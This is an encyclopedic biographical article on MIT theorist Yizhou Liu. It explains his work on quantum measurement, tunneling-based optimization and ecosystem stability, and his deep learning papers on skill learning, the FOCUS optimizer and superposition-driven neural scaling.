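# Yizhou Liu: from quantum theory and ecology to the theory of deep learning

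## Education, early quantum research and ecology at MIT

Yizhou Liu (刘逸舟) is a theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who uses methods from physics to study ecosystems and artificial intelligence. He is best known for *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a 2025 paper with Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on why larger language models make smaller errors. It was a runner-up for the best paper award at that year's NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

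A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss measures how badly it predicts the next one. Larger models have lower loss, and the loss falls as a power law, c/m^a, where m is a measure of model size, such as width. The exponent a sets how fast the loss falls as m grows, and the coefficient c sets the overall scale of the loss. With an exponent of 1, doubling m halves the loss. Researchers call this pattern a neural scaling law, and it also appears when training data or computing power grows. A model's width (m) is the number of dimensions in the vectors it uses for its internal representations, and its depth (ℓ) is the number of layers those vectors pass through. A feature is something the model represents, such as a token or a concept. Language models have far more features than dimensions, and the 2025 paper attributes the fall of loss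 with width to the resulting crowding.

Liu came to that subject by a roundabout route. He took his bachelor's degree in the Tsien Excellence in Engineering Program at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and his papers from those years give his department as Engineering Mechanics. On his homepage Liu names four professors with whom he worked there: Tongyang Li, Weijie Su, Shunlong Luo and Min Chen. Li's post was in computer science at Peking University and Su's in statistics at the University of Pennsylvania, so even as an undergraduate he was working some way outside mechanics. He then entered MIT's Department of Mechanical Engineering, with the physicist Jeff Gore as his adviser, and received a master's degree in 2024. In June 2026 his homepage still described him as a PhD student and mentioned no finished doctorate. (Several other scientists publish as Yizhou Liu, including a physicist at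 Tongji University. Liu Ziyin, another theorist at MIT, is a different person too.)

### Quantum measurement

Physicists have long held that measuring a quantum system disturbs it, and that a more informative measurement generally disturbs it more. *Relating measurement disturbance, information and orthogonality* (Liu and DeBrota, 2021) expresses this relationship as an exact equation that includes a third quantity, orthogonality, which earlier versions had left implicit.

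In a quantum system with d perfectly distinguishable states (d = 2 for a single qubit), a measurement with n possible outcomes is a list of n operators, one per outcome, that add up to the identity. In the textbook case, n is at most d and the operators are orthogonal. General measurements can have more than d outcomes, but their operators must then overlap. The space of operators has d² dimensions and so has many orthogonal directions, but the operators must also be positive because probabilities cannot be negative, and this rules out most of those directions.

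Liu and DeBrota defined the disturbance D as the distance between what the measurement does to states on average and doing nothing at all. The measurement strength R is the information that the measurement yields about a system of which one knows nothing beforehand; it runs from 0 to d − 1. Their "orthogonality" O, despite its name, grows as the operators depart further from an orthonormal set. The three obey

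D = 2d(R + 1) − d² − n + O.

For fixed d and n, more information or more overlap increases disturbance. When n lies between d and d², the overlap term is at least (n − d)²/(n − 1). The measurements that reach this minimum come from equiangular tight frames. These are sets of vectors, more numerous than the dimensions of their space, in which every pair meets at the same angle. For a qubit, the textbook measurement has two outcomes, R = 1, no overlap and a disturbance of 2. The symmetric four-outcome measurement also has R = 1, and its outcome probabilities determine the state completely, yet its disturbance is only 4/3. Liu and DeBrota concluded that symmetric measurements of this kind are the closest quantum analogue of an ideal classical measurement, which would reveal everything about a system without disturbing it. Equiangular tight frames reappear in Liu and colleagues' 2025 work as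 the arrangement toward which a model's feature vectors tend.

In the same year, Liu and Shunlong Luo published a paper, also in *Physical Review A*, on how to quantify the unsharpness, or fuzziness, of a measurement. They based their measure on the difference between the total uncertainty of a measurement and the uncertainty of its associated observables, and found that projective and equiangular measurements lie at the extremes. Its main advantage is that it does not depend on the numbers assigned to the outcomes. A follow-up by someone else, *Quantifying unsharpness of observables in an outcome-independent way* (2022), appeared within two months and described Liu and Luo's work in its abstract as "a very beautiful measure".

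### Tunneling out of a valley

The next project was closer to machine learning. Training a neural network means searching for low points on a landscape whose height is the loss. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, moves downhill in small noisy steps, and the noise acts much as heat acts on a particle. To reach another valley, the particle must wait until random kicks carry it over the ridge. Liu, Su and Li (2022) worked out when a quantum particle, which can pass through the ridge, would get there sooner. Their paper, *On Quantum Speedups for Nonconvex Optimization via Quantum Tunneling Walks*, appeared in the journal *Quantum* in 2023.

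The classical waiting time grows roughly as e^(2H/s), where H is the height of the ridge and s is the step size, which also sets the strength of the noise. The quantum waiting time grows as e^(S₀/h), where h plays the role of Planck's constant and S₀ is the integral of the square root of the landscape's height along the path across the ridge. For a ridge with vertical sides, height H and width w, S₀ is w√H. Making that ridge four times as high quadruples the classical exponent but only doubles the quantum one. If the ridge is then narrowed to a quarter of its width, the quantum exponent falls to half its original value, while the classical one does not change. Tunneling is therefore faster where barriers are high but thin.

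If two valleys match, a particle resting in the left one is an equal combination of two wave states, each spread over both valleys. The two states differ in energy by a tiny amount ΔE, so they drift out of phase, and after a time π/ΔE they combine to form a particle resting in the right valley. A thinner barrier makes ΔE larger and the crossing faster. The algorithm, the quantum tunneling walk, starts from a known minimum, lets the wave evolve, and measures the particle's position at a random time, because quantum evolution never settles down the way a noisy descent does. Repeated runs find the other minima.

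Liu and colleagues found that a symmetric arrangement of valleys also favours the walk, since each valley can then exchange waves with the others. Flat valley floors help too, because at equal accuracy they permit a larger h than s. Energy is conserved, so a particle tunnels efficiently only between valleys of nearly equal depth, and the analysis therefore covers only landscapes on which every local minimum is also a global one. The walk is a way to find other minima once one has been reached, which can be useful because two minima with the same training loss may perform very differently on new data.

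The paper's most striking result is a proof that, on one family of landscapes, the walk needs a number of queries polynomial in the dimension, while any classical algorithm limited to local information needs exponentially many. Liu and his coauthors built those landscapes for this purpose. On a more natural problem, splitting a tensor into its orthogonal components, the paper's bound on the walk's running time is still exponential in the dimension. The paper is best read as an account of when tunneling helps, rather than as a proposed training method.

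### Ecology in Gore's group

Gore is himself a physicist who moved into ecology. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Ecosystem Dynamics That Can Make or Break an Invasion* (2025), his group grows bacteria from the MIT campus in plastic plates with 96 small wells, each a miniature ecosystem that the researchers can copy and perturb. In 2022 the group reported that these communities go through phases as the number of species or the strength of their interactions increases. At first every population holds steady, then some species die out, and then the surviving populations fluctuate wildly. Gore, quoted in Lab Manager, said that the phase diagram "summarizes a great deal of information in a very simple form". Jiliang Hu, who led that work, became Liu's co-author on theoretical work.

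The theory behind such diagrams starts with Robert May. Before 1970, as *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* recounts, ecologists widely believed that diversity made ecosystems more stable. May's 1972 paper in *Nature*, *Will a large complex system be stable?*, upset this with a very spare argument. Suppose N species sit at equilibrium, and that each, if nudged, would return on its own at a rate of 1. Now let every species also affect every other by a random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Whether a nudge dies away or grows depends on the eigenvalues of the table of all these effects, and stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part. For a large random table the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 with radius σ√N. The disc stays on the safe side of zero only if

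σ√N < 1.

With σ = 0.1, the limit is about a hundred species. More species or stronger interactions widen the disc until some disturbance grows instead of fading. Yet species-rich ecosystems such as rainforests persist. Critics soon objected that May's random tables left out the structure of real food webs, in which species occupy trophic levels (positions in a food chain, such as resources or the consumers that eat them).

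In his master's thesis, *Stability and Dynamics of Resource Consumer Ecosystems* (2024), Liu began with communities small enough to represent in a diagram. He defined a species' niche as the resources that promote its growth, and distinguished these from the resources it mostly eats. The two can differ, since a bacterium may consume a lot of a sugar from which it gains little and starve a neighbour that depends on it. The community loses stability when the mismatch between what species eat and what makes them grow exceeds the distance between neighbouring niches, so that species encroach more on each other's niches than on their own. The degree of encroachment also predicts how many species remain after stability is lost. Liu, Hu, Gore and another colleague published work on this mechanism in *Physical Review X* in 2025, as *Complex ecosystems lose stability when resource consumption is out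 of niche*.

In *Ecosystem stability relies on diversity difference between trophic levels*, Liu, Hu and Gore (2024) tested whether adding consumers to a fixed set of resources steadily reduces stability, as it should if encroachment causes instability, and found that it does not.

Their model has N predators and M prey (or consumers and resources; the mathematics is the same). A predator's growth rate is the sum of consumption × yield × prey abundance over all its prey, minus its mortality and a weak self-regulation. Yield is the efficiency with which it turns a given prey into more of itself. Prey replenish themselves and lose what the predators take. Predators interact with each other only through their food. When every yield is equal, the community is always stable, so they let yields vary at random from pair to pair, which produces encroachment. They then fixed the prey at 48 species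 and ran simulations with 1 to 128 predators. As the number of predators rose, communities lost stability, as expected, but then regained it. Varying the number of prey species gave the same pattern. When they plotted the results for different numbers of prey against the ratio N/M, the curves overlapped, with the most unstable communities near N = M.

The explanation runs through random matrices, as May's did. Let Λ be the table of effects of prey on predators and Vᵀ the table of effects of predators on prey. Their product ΛVᵀ describes how predators affect one another by way of the food supply. Each eigenvalue μ of this product yields growth rates λ for the whole community through λ(λ + a) = μ, where a is the strength with which prey regulate themselves. In a large community μ is tiny compared with a, so the growth rate that matters is roughly μ/a, and its sign depends on μ alone. A theorem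 on random products, the non-Hermitian Marchenko–Pastur law, then places the μ's in an ellipse. It has its centre at −ρ(1 + N/M) and reaches √(N/M)(1 + ρ²) to either side. Here ρ is the correlation between the good that a prey does a predator and the harm that the predator does that prey; it equals 1 if all yields are the same. Requiring the ellipse to stay left of zero gives an inequality with two separate solutions, √(N/M) ≤ ρ and √(N/M) ≥ 1/ρ, which the authors write as one condition:

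ρ ≥ min(√(N/M), √(M/N)).

That is the whole phenomenon in a line. Suppose yields vary with a standard deviation of three-eighths of their mean, and take the uniformly distributed consumption rates that the authors used. Their formula for the correlation then gives ρ = 0.8, and the criterion forbids any ratio N/M between 0.64 and about 1.56. With 48 prey species, 20 predators would be stable, 50 would not, and 100 would be stable again. (In communities of finite size the edges blur.)

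May's rule is a special case of this result. When predators are fewer than prey, Liu's condition has exactly May's form, with an effective interaction strength σ = 1/(ρ√M), so fewer prey or more erratic yields amount to stronger interactions. May's rule does not cover the case where predators outnumber prey. One can consider this case from the prey's side, where prey affect each other through shared predators and additional predators dilute those effects. Liu and coauthors admit that they have no satisfying ecological intuition for why crowding among the predators should stop mattering. They also note a related phenomenon in machine learning called "double descent", in which additional training data first raises a model's error and then lowers it, and which has a similar origin in the Marchenko–Pastur law.

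It is less clear how far these results apply to nature. They held in some extensions of the model. Cross-feeding, where consumers produce resources for each other, lowers ρ but doesn't change the criterion. In simulations with three levels, communities were least stable when the top and bottom levels together had about as many species as the middle. The results depend more on other assumptions. Without self-regulation among predators, N can hardly exceed M, because species that live off the same few resources exclude one another, so the return to stability is not seen. The model also has no interactions within a level. In small communities, the criterion can fail. For example, the classic model of one predator and one prey passes the test on ΛVᵀ but has no stable equilibrium.

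Liu and colleagues acknowledge that field evidence is thin, since few studies both count the species at each level and track the dynamics. They suggest that their theory could explain why diversity stabilizes communities in some field studies but not in others, and that grassland experiments may have found a stabilizing effect because they added plants relative to herbivores. This is plausible but needs care, because empirical work mostly measures how much a community fluctuates over the years, while May and Liu calculate its return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. *Opposing diversity–stability relationships within versus between aquatic producers and consumers* stresses that these kinds of stability are fundamentally different, and a grassland could be stable by one measure and unstable by the other. Theorists have continued to look for answers to May in the food supply. *Resource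 diversity begets stability in complex ecosystems*, a preprint of October 2025, also models the resources explicitly, and its main result fits the half of Liu's diagram in which resources outnumber consumers.

### A bird's method

Ecology remains one of the two research areas on Liu's homepage. The other is the "physics of AI", which he took up while still in Gore's group. He says the two are connected by "emergence", the way complex things such as life and intelligence arise from simpler parts, and he describes his work as unified by method rather than field. He calls himself a "bird", after the physicist Freeman Dyson's essay *Birds and Frogs*, which divides mathematicians into birds, who survey wide territory from above, and frogs, who work on one problem in detail.

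Liu summarizes his method with the title of a popular book by George Gamow, *One Two Three… Infinity*. He takes it to mean that exact understanding is possible for systems with one, two or three parts, through the theory of dynamical systems, and for systems with infinitely many, through statistical mechanics. His papers fit this description fairly well. The tunneling argument is based on a pair of wells, and the thesis moves directly from the geometry of a few species to random matrices, whose laws become exact only as the number of species goes to infinity. His stability criterion is least reliable between these two cases, as in a community of ten species.

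## First machine learning papers, with Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark

In June 2024, Liu published his first paper on how neural networks train, *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (Liu, 2024), which he wrote alone. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Weijie Su, his co-author on quantum tunneling, for introducing him to the problem, and Ziming Liu, then a doctoral student in MIT's physics department, for discussing the intuitions behind it.

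The learning rate sets how large a step gradient descent takes down the slope of the loss. If it is too large, the loss grows without limit. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) had found that the border between settings that work and settings that fail is fractal, meaning that it shows new detail at every magnification. Yizhou Liu looked for the simplest loss function that produces such a border. On the parabola x², each step multiplies x by 1 − 2s, where s is the learning rate, so there is a single border at s = 1. When he added a ripple, ε cos(2πx/λ), the border became fractal once ε/λ² passed roughly 1/(2π²), or 0.05. The function also stops being convex, or bending upward everywhere, at that point. He could not explain why non-convexity produces fractals, and he left the connection to real networks for later work.

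None of this explains why Liu changed field. His homepage gives his aims but not his reason for the change. He writes that he hopes to use an understanding of AI to design more powerful systems, and that he wants to do "more useful works in general". The papers below use the language of resources and competition, much as an ecologist would, but this doesn't show that ecology led him to them. His future co-authors were already using this vocabulary in a paper he did not write, and he doesn't give the similarity as his reason.

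Ziming Liu and Eric Michaud were both students of Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who became known for his work in cosmology before turning to machine learning. Ziming Liu worked on what he calls the physics of AI, and also on AI models built from physical ideas. In an interview for *AI + Science*, by the research network AIVO, he said he was most proud of his doctoral work on the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a neural network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. He and Tegmark later adapted it for scientific discovery. He finished his doctorate in 2025 and moved to Stanford; Tsinghua University's profile, *Ziming LIU*, now lists him as an assistant professor. Michaud studied how to break neural networks into parts, and his CV gives the title of his 2025 thesis as *Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts*. By April 2026 he was at the Astera Institute.

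### Two precursors

Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way to reconcile the two. They supposed that knowledge comes in discrete units, or "quanta", each of them a fact or skill that a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law, so that the k-th most common is needed in proportion to k^(−α), with α above 1. A network that has learned the first n skills still fails wherever it needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of those later skills gives

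remaining loss ∝ n^(−(α−1)).

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and loss falls with model size as a power law with exponent α − 1. With α = 1.4, doubling the parameters removes about a quarter of the remaining loss. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, loss also falls with training time as a power law, with a smaller exponent, (α − 1)/α.

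Michaud and his co-authors tested this on a sparse parity task they built to fit the theory. It had 500 subtasks, and in each the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, at its own scale, and the average over all of them was a smooth power law. The evidence from language was weaker. They clustered 10,000 tokens by which parameters of a small language model each token's prediction depended on. Cluster size fell with rank with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. For most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes instead of one, which fits the theory only if most tokens draw on many skills at once. Michaud and his colleagues said their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete. Researchers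 still dispute whether scaling laws come from power laws in the data at all.

The second precursor was already a collaboration between Gore's group and Tegmark's. In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2024) treated neurons as a resource that subtasks compete for. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute x², with a penalty that switched off neurons it did not need, and found that the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number still in use. When the network had two such tasks, the more heavily weighted one took more neurons, and the ratio between their neuron counts stayed constant as the total grew. If every subtask's neuron count grows in proportion to the total number in use, N, the loss of the whole task also falls as 1/N.

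To get from neurons to parameters, they assumed that N is proportional to width and that designers scale depth along with width. A model's parameter count is roughly width² × depth, so it grows as N³, and loss should fall as the parameter count to the power −1/3. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study had measured an exponent of −0.34 for language models. They were pleased by the match but acknowledged that it "could be a pure coincidence". Their argument also implies that adding depth stops helping beyond some point. In these experiments each neuron served only one task, probably because the network was large for such simple work. Language models have many more tasks per neuron. The only record of Yizhou Liu's involvement in the 2024 paper is a line thanking him for helpful discussion.

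### The Domino effect

Yizhou Liu joined the collaboration as an author in January 2025 with *Physics of Skill Learning*, whose other authors include Ziming Liu, Michaud, Gore and Tegmark. Ziming Liu is the first and corresponding author, and the paper does not describe each author's contribution. Its acknowledgements include the members of a "PLS AI Journal Club". PLS presumably stands for Physics of Living Systems, the MIT group that Yizhou Liu gave as his affiliation in 2024, so a reading group there may have helped bring the authors together.

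They first trained a small network on two sparse parity tasks, one appearing ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, when it should have taken about ten times as long. Rapid progress on it began only once the network had learned the more common task, like one domino knocking over the next.

Their explanation depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter) into a step. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Sign gradient descent uses only the gradient's sign and moves every parameter by the same amount. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, divides a running average of the gradient by its recent typical size, which puts it between the two. Suppose a common skill and a rare one both contribute to the gradient of the same parameters. The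 common skill's contribution is larger, so it determines nearly every sign, and the rare skill has almost no influence on the step. Once the network has learned the common skill, that contribution vanishes and the rare skill determines the signs. The steps are as large as before, so the second skill takes no longer to learn than the first.

The *Geometry model* puts this in a form that can be simulated. Each skill i is a direction tᵢ in parameter space, and the level of the skill is how far training has moved the network along that direction: sᵢ = (θ − θ₀)·tᵢ, where θ stands for the parameters and θ₀ for their starting values. The loss is the sum of pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)², where pᵢ is the skill's frequency. The model includes the parameters and the optimizer but not the content of the tasks or how a network computes them.

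The *Resource model* drops the individual parameters as well. It keeps only uᵢ = 1 − sᵢ, the part of each skill still to be learned, and divides a fixed capacity for learning among the skills according to the strength of their pull:

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀).

Here η is an overall speed, and N₀ is capacity that goes to no skill, for instance because noise keeps disturbing skills already learned. N₀ represents all the details of the optimizer and has to be fitted to the Geometry model. The fitted value hardly depended on the number of skills or their frequencies, so it seems to describe the optimizer and not the data.

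With two skills of frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, η = 1 and N₀ = 0, the common skill gets nine-tenths of the capacity at first. Dividing one equation by the other shows that u₂ = u₁^(1/9) at all times. When the common skill is 90% learned, at t = 1.13, u₁ is 0.1 and u₂ is still 0.77, so the rare skill is only 23% learned. By then little of the common skill is left to learn, and the rare one already gets 46% of the capacity. It takes until t = 1.9 to reach 90%, 1.7 times as long as the common skill took. Under plain gradient descent it would have taken nine times as long. Making the rare skill even rarer raises the ratio from 1.7 to only about two.

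The *Domino model* assumes that skill frequencies are so far apart that only the order of the skills matters, and that no resources are wasted. Each skill takes a time t₀ to learn, and the next starts when the previous one is finished, so n skills take nt₀. In the example, the second skill would start from nothing at t = 1, whereas in the Resource model it is already 23% learned by then. The approximation is good when frequencies fall steeply from one skill to the next, but poor for skills of similar frequency, which the simulated networks learned along smoother, overlapping curves.

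### What the three models imply

In the Domino model, the n-th skill is learned at a time proportional to n, rather than to 1/pₙ as in the quantization model, so loss falls with training steps with the same exponent as with parameters, α − 1. Chinchilla's original fits gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, but a later reanalysis gave 0.34 and 0.37, which are closer to equal. In experiments with real networks trained on Michaud's 500 subtasks, the exponents depended partly on the settings of the optimizer, Adam. For the best settings they tended to fall between the two models' predictions, so neither model is right even on a task designed for the theory.

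Both models also predict an exponent of zero at α = 1, the value usually assumed for language. The Geometry model does better, giving an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which again matches Chinchilla's. It used 1,000 skills and fewer dimensions than skills, so the skill directions had to overlap. Song's group had arrived at nearly the same figure a year earlier by a different argument, so matching this one exponent is weak evidence for either mechanism.

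The Geometry model runs in seconds, and Ziming Liu and colleagues recommend it for testing optimizers. In it, the optimizer AdEMAMix, which keeps a very long memory of past gradients, beat Adam when gradients were noisy but tended to overshoot when they were not. The Lion optimizer learned fast at first and then fluctuated, as it does in real training. The models also led the team to try giving more weight to rare skills. Nobody knows how to measure skill frequencies in ordinary text, so they used high loss as a stand-in for rarity and weighted each token by its own loss while training GPT-2, a small language model. Doing this for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps helped most. Continuing for longer reduced the gain and could slow training, probably because some high-loss tokens are merely noise.

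Some skills depend on others. A network that knows the parity of bits 1 and 2, and that of bits 3 and 4, can combine them to get the parity of all four. Networks learned the four-bit task right after the two simpler ones. When the researchers replaced it with the parity of four unrelated bits, learning came much later, which shows that the network had been building on the simpler skills. The Resource model reproduces the first case if the third skill's rate is multiplied by a factor that stays small until the other two are well under way. For the unrelated task, the researchers had to raise the skill's frequency by hand partway through training, from 0.0045 to 0.08, to match the curve, so the model describes this result more than it predicts it.

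The authors argue that a network can learn several skills faster if each skill has its own parameters. Under sign gradient descent, a skill that can use d parameters learns at a speed proportional to √d. If n skills share all d parameters and are learned one after another, the total time is proportional to n/√d. If each has d/n parameters to itself, it learns more slowly, but all the skills are learned at once, and the total time is proportional to √n/√d. For 100 skills, that is ten times faster. The authors tested this on a network that had to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. In an ordinary network, the rarer task took at least about twice as long as the other in almost all of 100 runs, while in a network split into two halves the times were usually about equal. Splitting a network this way requires knowing the skills beforehand, and no one knows them for language.

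The paper lists other limitations. The models describe only training data and so cannot represent overfitting, their loss functions are convex, and there is no method for identifying the skills in a real dataset.

### FOCUS

Yizhou Liu was first author of the other January 2025 paper, *FOCUS*, with Ziming Liu and Gore. They describe the loss landscape of a language model as a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor, and the valley narrows as it descends. They inferred this mostly from what works in practice. Adam, which copes well with directions of very different steepness, beats plain gradient descent, and lowering the learning rate late in training helps, as it should if the valley narrows.

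Their starting puzzle was an optimizer called Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of the gradient and always steps by the same amount. It ought to bounce between the walls of such a valley. But Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models*, had found that it does about as well as Adam. To see why, Yizhou Liu and his co-authors built a valley with two parameters,

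L = (a/2)u²v² − cu,

where u runs along the floor, v runs across it, and the walls steepen as u grows. They then made the gradient noisy. Adam shortens its steps whenever gradients fluctuate. That is right when the fluctuation comes from bouncing off the walls, but when it comes from noise, Adam slows down for no good reason. Signum won whenever the noise was large relative to the steepness. A small network trained to recognize handwritten digits behaved the same way: Signum did better with small, noisy batches of data and Adam with large ones.

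FOCUS adds to Signum a pull toward the recent average of the parameters. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step, the update is

θ → θ − η[sign(m) + γ sign(θ − θ̄)],

where m is the averaged gradient, θ̄ the averaged parameters and γ the strength of the pull, set to 0.2. A parameter moving steadily ahead of its average takes steps of 0.8η. One that has overshot, and whose gradient now points back toward the average, takes steps of 1.2η. The trajectory therefore stays close to the valley floor without the drastic slowing that affects Adam. The authors compare it to a gas whose particles attract each other, so that the attraction works against the spreading effect of the noise.

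They tested FOCUS on a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. On their own machines, which used a low-precision number format, Signum was unstable even at a reduced learning rate. Adam was stable only at a sixth of its usual rate, which made it slow, while FOCUS was stable at the full rate. Yizhou Liu and colleagues admit that this advantage might disappear on better hardware. For a fairer test, they took the best Adam curve from another group's paper, which used a number format less prone to instability. FOCUS reached about the same loss in 50,000 steps as Adam did in 100,000.

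The result is promising, but it rests on only one small model, a few settings of FOCUS and a baseline that the authors copied instead of running themselves. They concluded that gradient noise may limit language model training more than is generally recognized, but FOCUS could have been faster for other reasons. In their toy model, FOCUS improved on Signum where the valley was steep, but it hardly widened the range of conditions in which Signum already beat Adam.

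FOCUS has had little visible uptake. Version 3.4.0 of pytorch-optimizers, an open-source collection of optimizers, added it, which makes it easy to try but doesn't show that it works at scale. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), a later study of Adam and Signum in language modelling, cites evidence that both beat plain gradient descent even without noise, so noise cannot be the only reason that sign-based methods succeed. Liu does not include FOCUS among the selected publications on his homepage, where the only machine learning paper is the one on superposition.

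## The superposition paper of 2025

Overlap between skills was a side issue in the Geometry model of January 2025. Four months later, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore made overlap the main subject of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They asked how much of a language model's loss arises because the model is too narrow to represent everything without overlap, and how quickly that part of the loss should shrink as the model gets wider.

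A model of width 1,000 can have at most 1,000 vectors at right angles to one another. If there are 50,000 features to represent, the model can use non-overlapping vectors for the 1,000 most common and leave out the rest, or it can have a vector for every feature and let the vectors overlap somewhat. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition. The quantization model, in which a network either has a skill or lacks it, resembles the first case. Liu and colleagues argue that real language models are much closer to the second, and that the loss then follows a different law.

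### The toy model

They adapted a small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had built at Anthropic. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature, and nearly all of them are zero. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, and its strength when present is a random number between 0 and 2. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and then restore it:

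h = Wx,  y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the weight matrix W is the vector that represents feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, averaged over many inputs. The network does not predict a next token, so all of its error comes from compressing x into fewer dimensions.

An example with three features in two dimensions shows how this works. The vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2, and the offsets are zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the network computes 1 for that feature and −1/2 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the network recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, each comes back at half strength, because 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Overlap therefore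 causes little error as long as few features are present at once.

Elhage's group had varied the amount of superposition mainly by making features rarer, which also changes the data. To keep the data fixed, Liu and his co-authors varied weight decay instead. Decay shrinks the features' vectors, and rare features appear too seldom for training to restore theirs, so under strong decay only the common features keep their vectors. When the researchers reversed the sign of the decay, so that short vectors grew, even the rarest features kept theirs.

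### Missing features and crowded features

Under weak superposition, the network represents roughly the m most frequent features without interference and outputs nothing for the others. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the features left out. If pᵢ falls with rank as i^(−α), this sum is the same as in the quantization model, with features in place of skills, and the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). Liu summarized this in the slides for his conference talk as "power law in, power law out". If the frequencies fall exponentially instead, the loss does too. Language poses the same problem as it did for the quantization model, because α is close to 1. The exponent is then close to zero, and widening a language model would hardly help.

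Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the error comes from interference between them. When feature j is present with strength v, the network also computes a false signal of v(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) for every other feature i. ReLU and the offsets remove some of these signals, and the rest add to the loss in proportion to the squared overlap, (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Geometry sets a floor under those overlaps. Take n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions and add up the squared overlaps of all n² pairs, counting each vector's overlap with itself. The total cannot be less than n²/m. The self-overlaps account for n of it, and sharing out the remainder among the other n(n − 1) pairs gives the Welch bound:

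mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 49,000 / (1,000 × 49,999), or 0.00098. In 2,000 dimensions it is 0.00048. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the unavoidable interference. The typical angle between two vectors increases only from about 88.2° to 88.7°, but there are so many pairs that this small difference matters.

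Random unit vectors in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, which is only slightly above the minimum. An equiangular tight frame makes the largest overlap as small as possible. These frames also appear in Liu's work on quantum measurement, which the paper cites. The vectors in the trained toy models tended toward such frames.

None of this geometry depends on how common each feature is. Liu and colleagues tried frequencies that fell with rank in a straight line, as a power law and exponentially, and under strong superposition the loss fell roughly as 1/m in all three cases. This is the "robust" scaling of the title. It has a limit, because if a few features account for nearly all the data, the network does better by favouring them. For power-law frequencies, the exponents they measured approximately followed the rule

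exponent = max{1, 2(α − 1)}.

The exponent stays at 1 until α reaches 1.5. At α = 2 it is 2, so doubling the width cuts the loss to a quarter. The rule is empirical, but Liu and colleagues have a tentative explanation. A space of m dimensions can hold at most about m²/2 equiangular vectors. If the network handles that many features well and the rest cause the loss, the sum of frequencies starts at rank m²/2 instead of m, which doubles the weak-superposition exponent. The formula has a question mark on the slide that gives this argument.

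The 1/m law is consistent with the well-known fact that a space can hold exponentially many vectors that are nearly at right angles. That result gives the number of vectors that fit for a given allowed overlap, while Liu fixes the number of vectors and finds how much they must overlap.

### The evidence from language models

A language model's last step is the part most like the toy model. The output matrix holds one vector of m numbers for each token. The model compares its final internal vector with each of these to give every token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Liu and his co-authors treated the tokens as the features, which Liu's slides label a "naive mapping". They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

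Every token had a vector of appreciable length, and the mean squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m. This shows that token vectors spread out over the available directions instead of bunching together, which would have made the overlaps larger. It shows little more than that, because a model that has to score every token can hardly do without a vector for each, and the Welch bound rules out a mean squared overlap much below 1/m.

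The loss is a better test because, with α near 1, weak superposition implies an exponent near 0 and strong superposition an exponent of 1. The researchers measured the models' losses on four collections of text, allowed for a part of the loss that does not depend on width, and fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This nearly rules out the weak regime, at least with tokens as features. The exponent is also about two standard errors below 1, possibly because wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so a fit on width alone mixes the two effects. A later fit with a separate term for depth gave a width exponent of 0.98.

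They also converted the Chinchilla exponent from parameters to width. The number of parameters in those models grows as width to the power 2.52 ± 0.03, so multiplying the parameter exponent by 2.52 gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. The agreement is welcome, but the Resource model of Song's group and the Geometry model had already matched the same Chinchilla number in other ways.

The resource model also predicts the 1/m law, but for nearly the opposite reason. In that model, many neurons serve one task and their errors average out, whereas in Liu's account too many features share too few dimensions. An exponent near 1 is consistent with both explanations. The evidence from language models is also observational, because the researchers analysed finished models that others had trained. The toy model was the only place where they varied superposition and saw the scaling change. Other theories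 predict different exponents. In one, a network fits a smooth function over data that lie on a d-dimensional surface, and its loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 4/d. Liu thinks this theory probably describes cases without strong superposition.

### Reception and a follow-up

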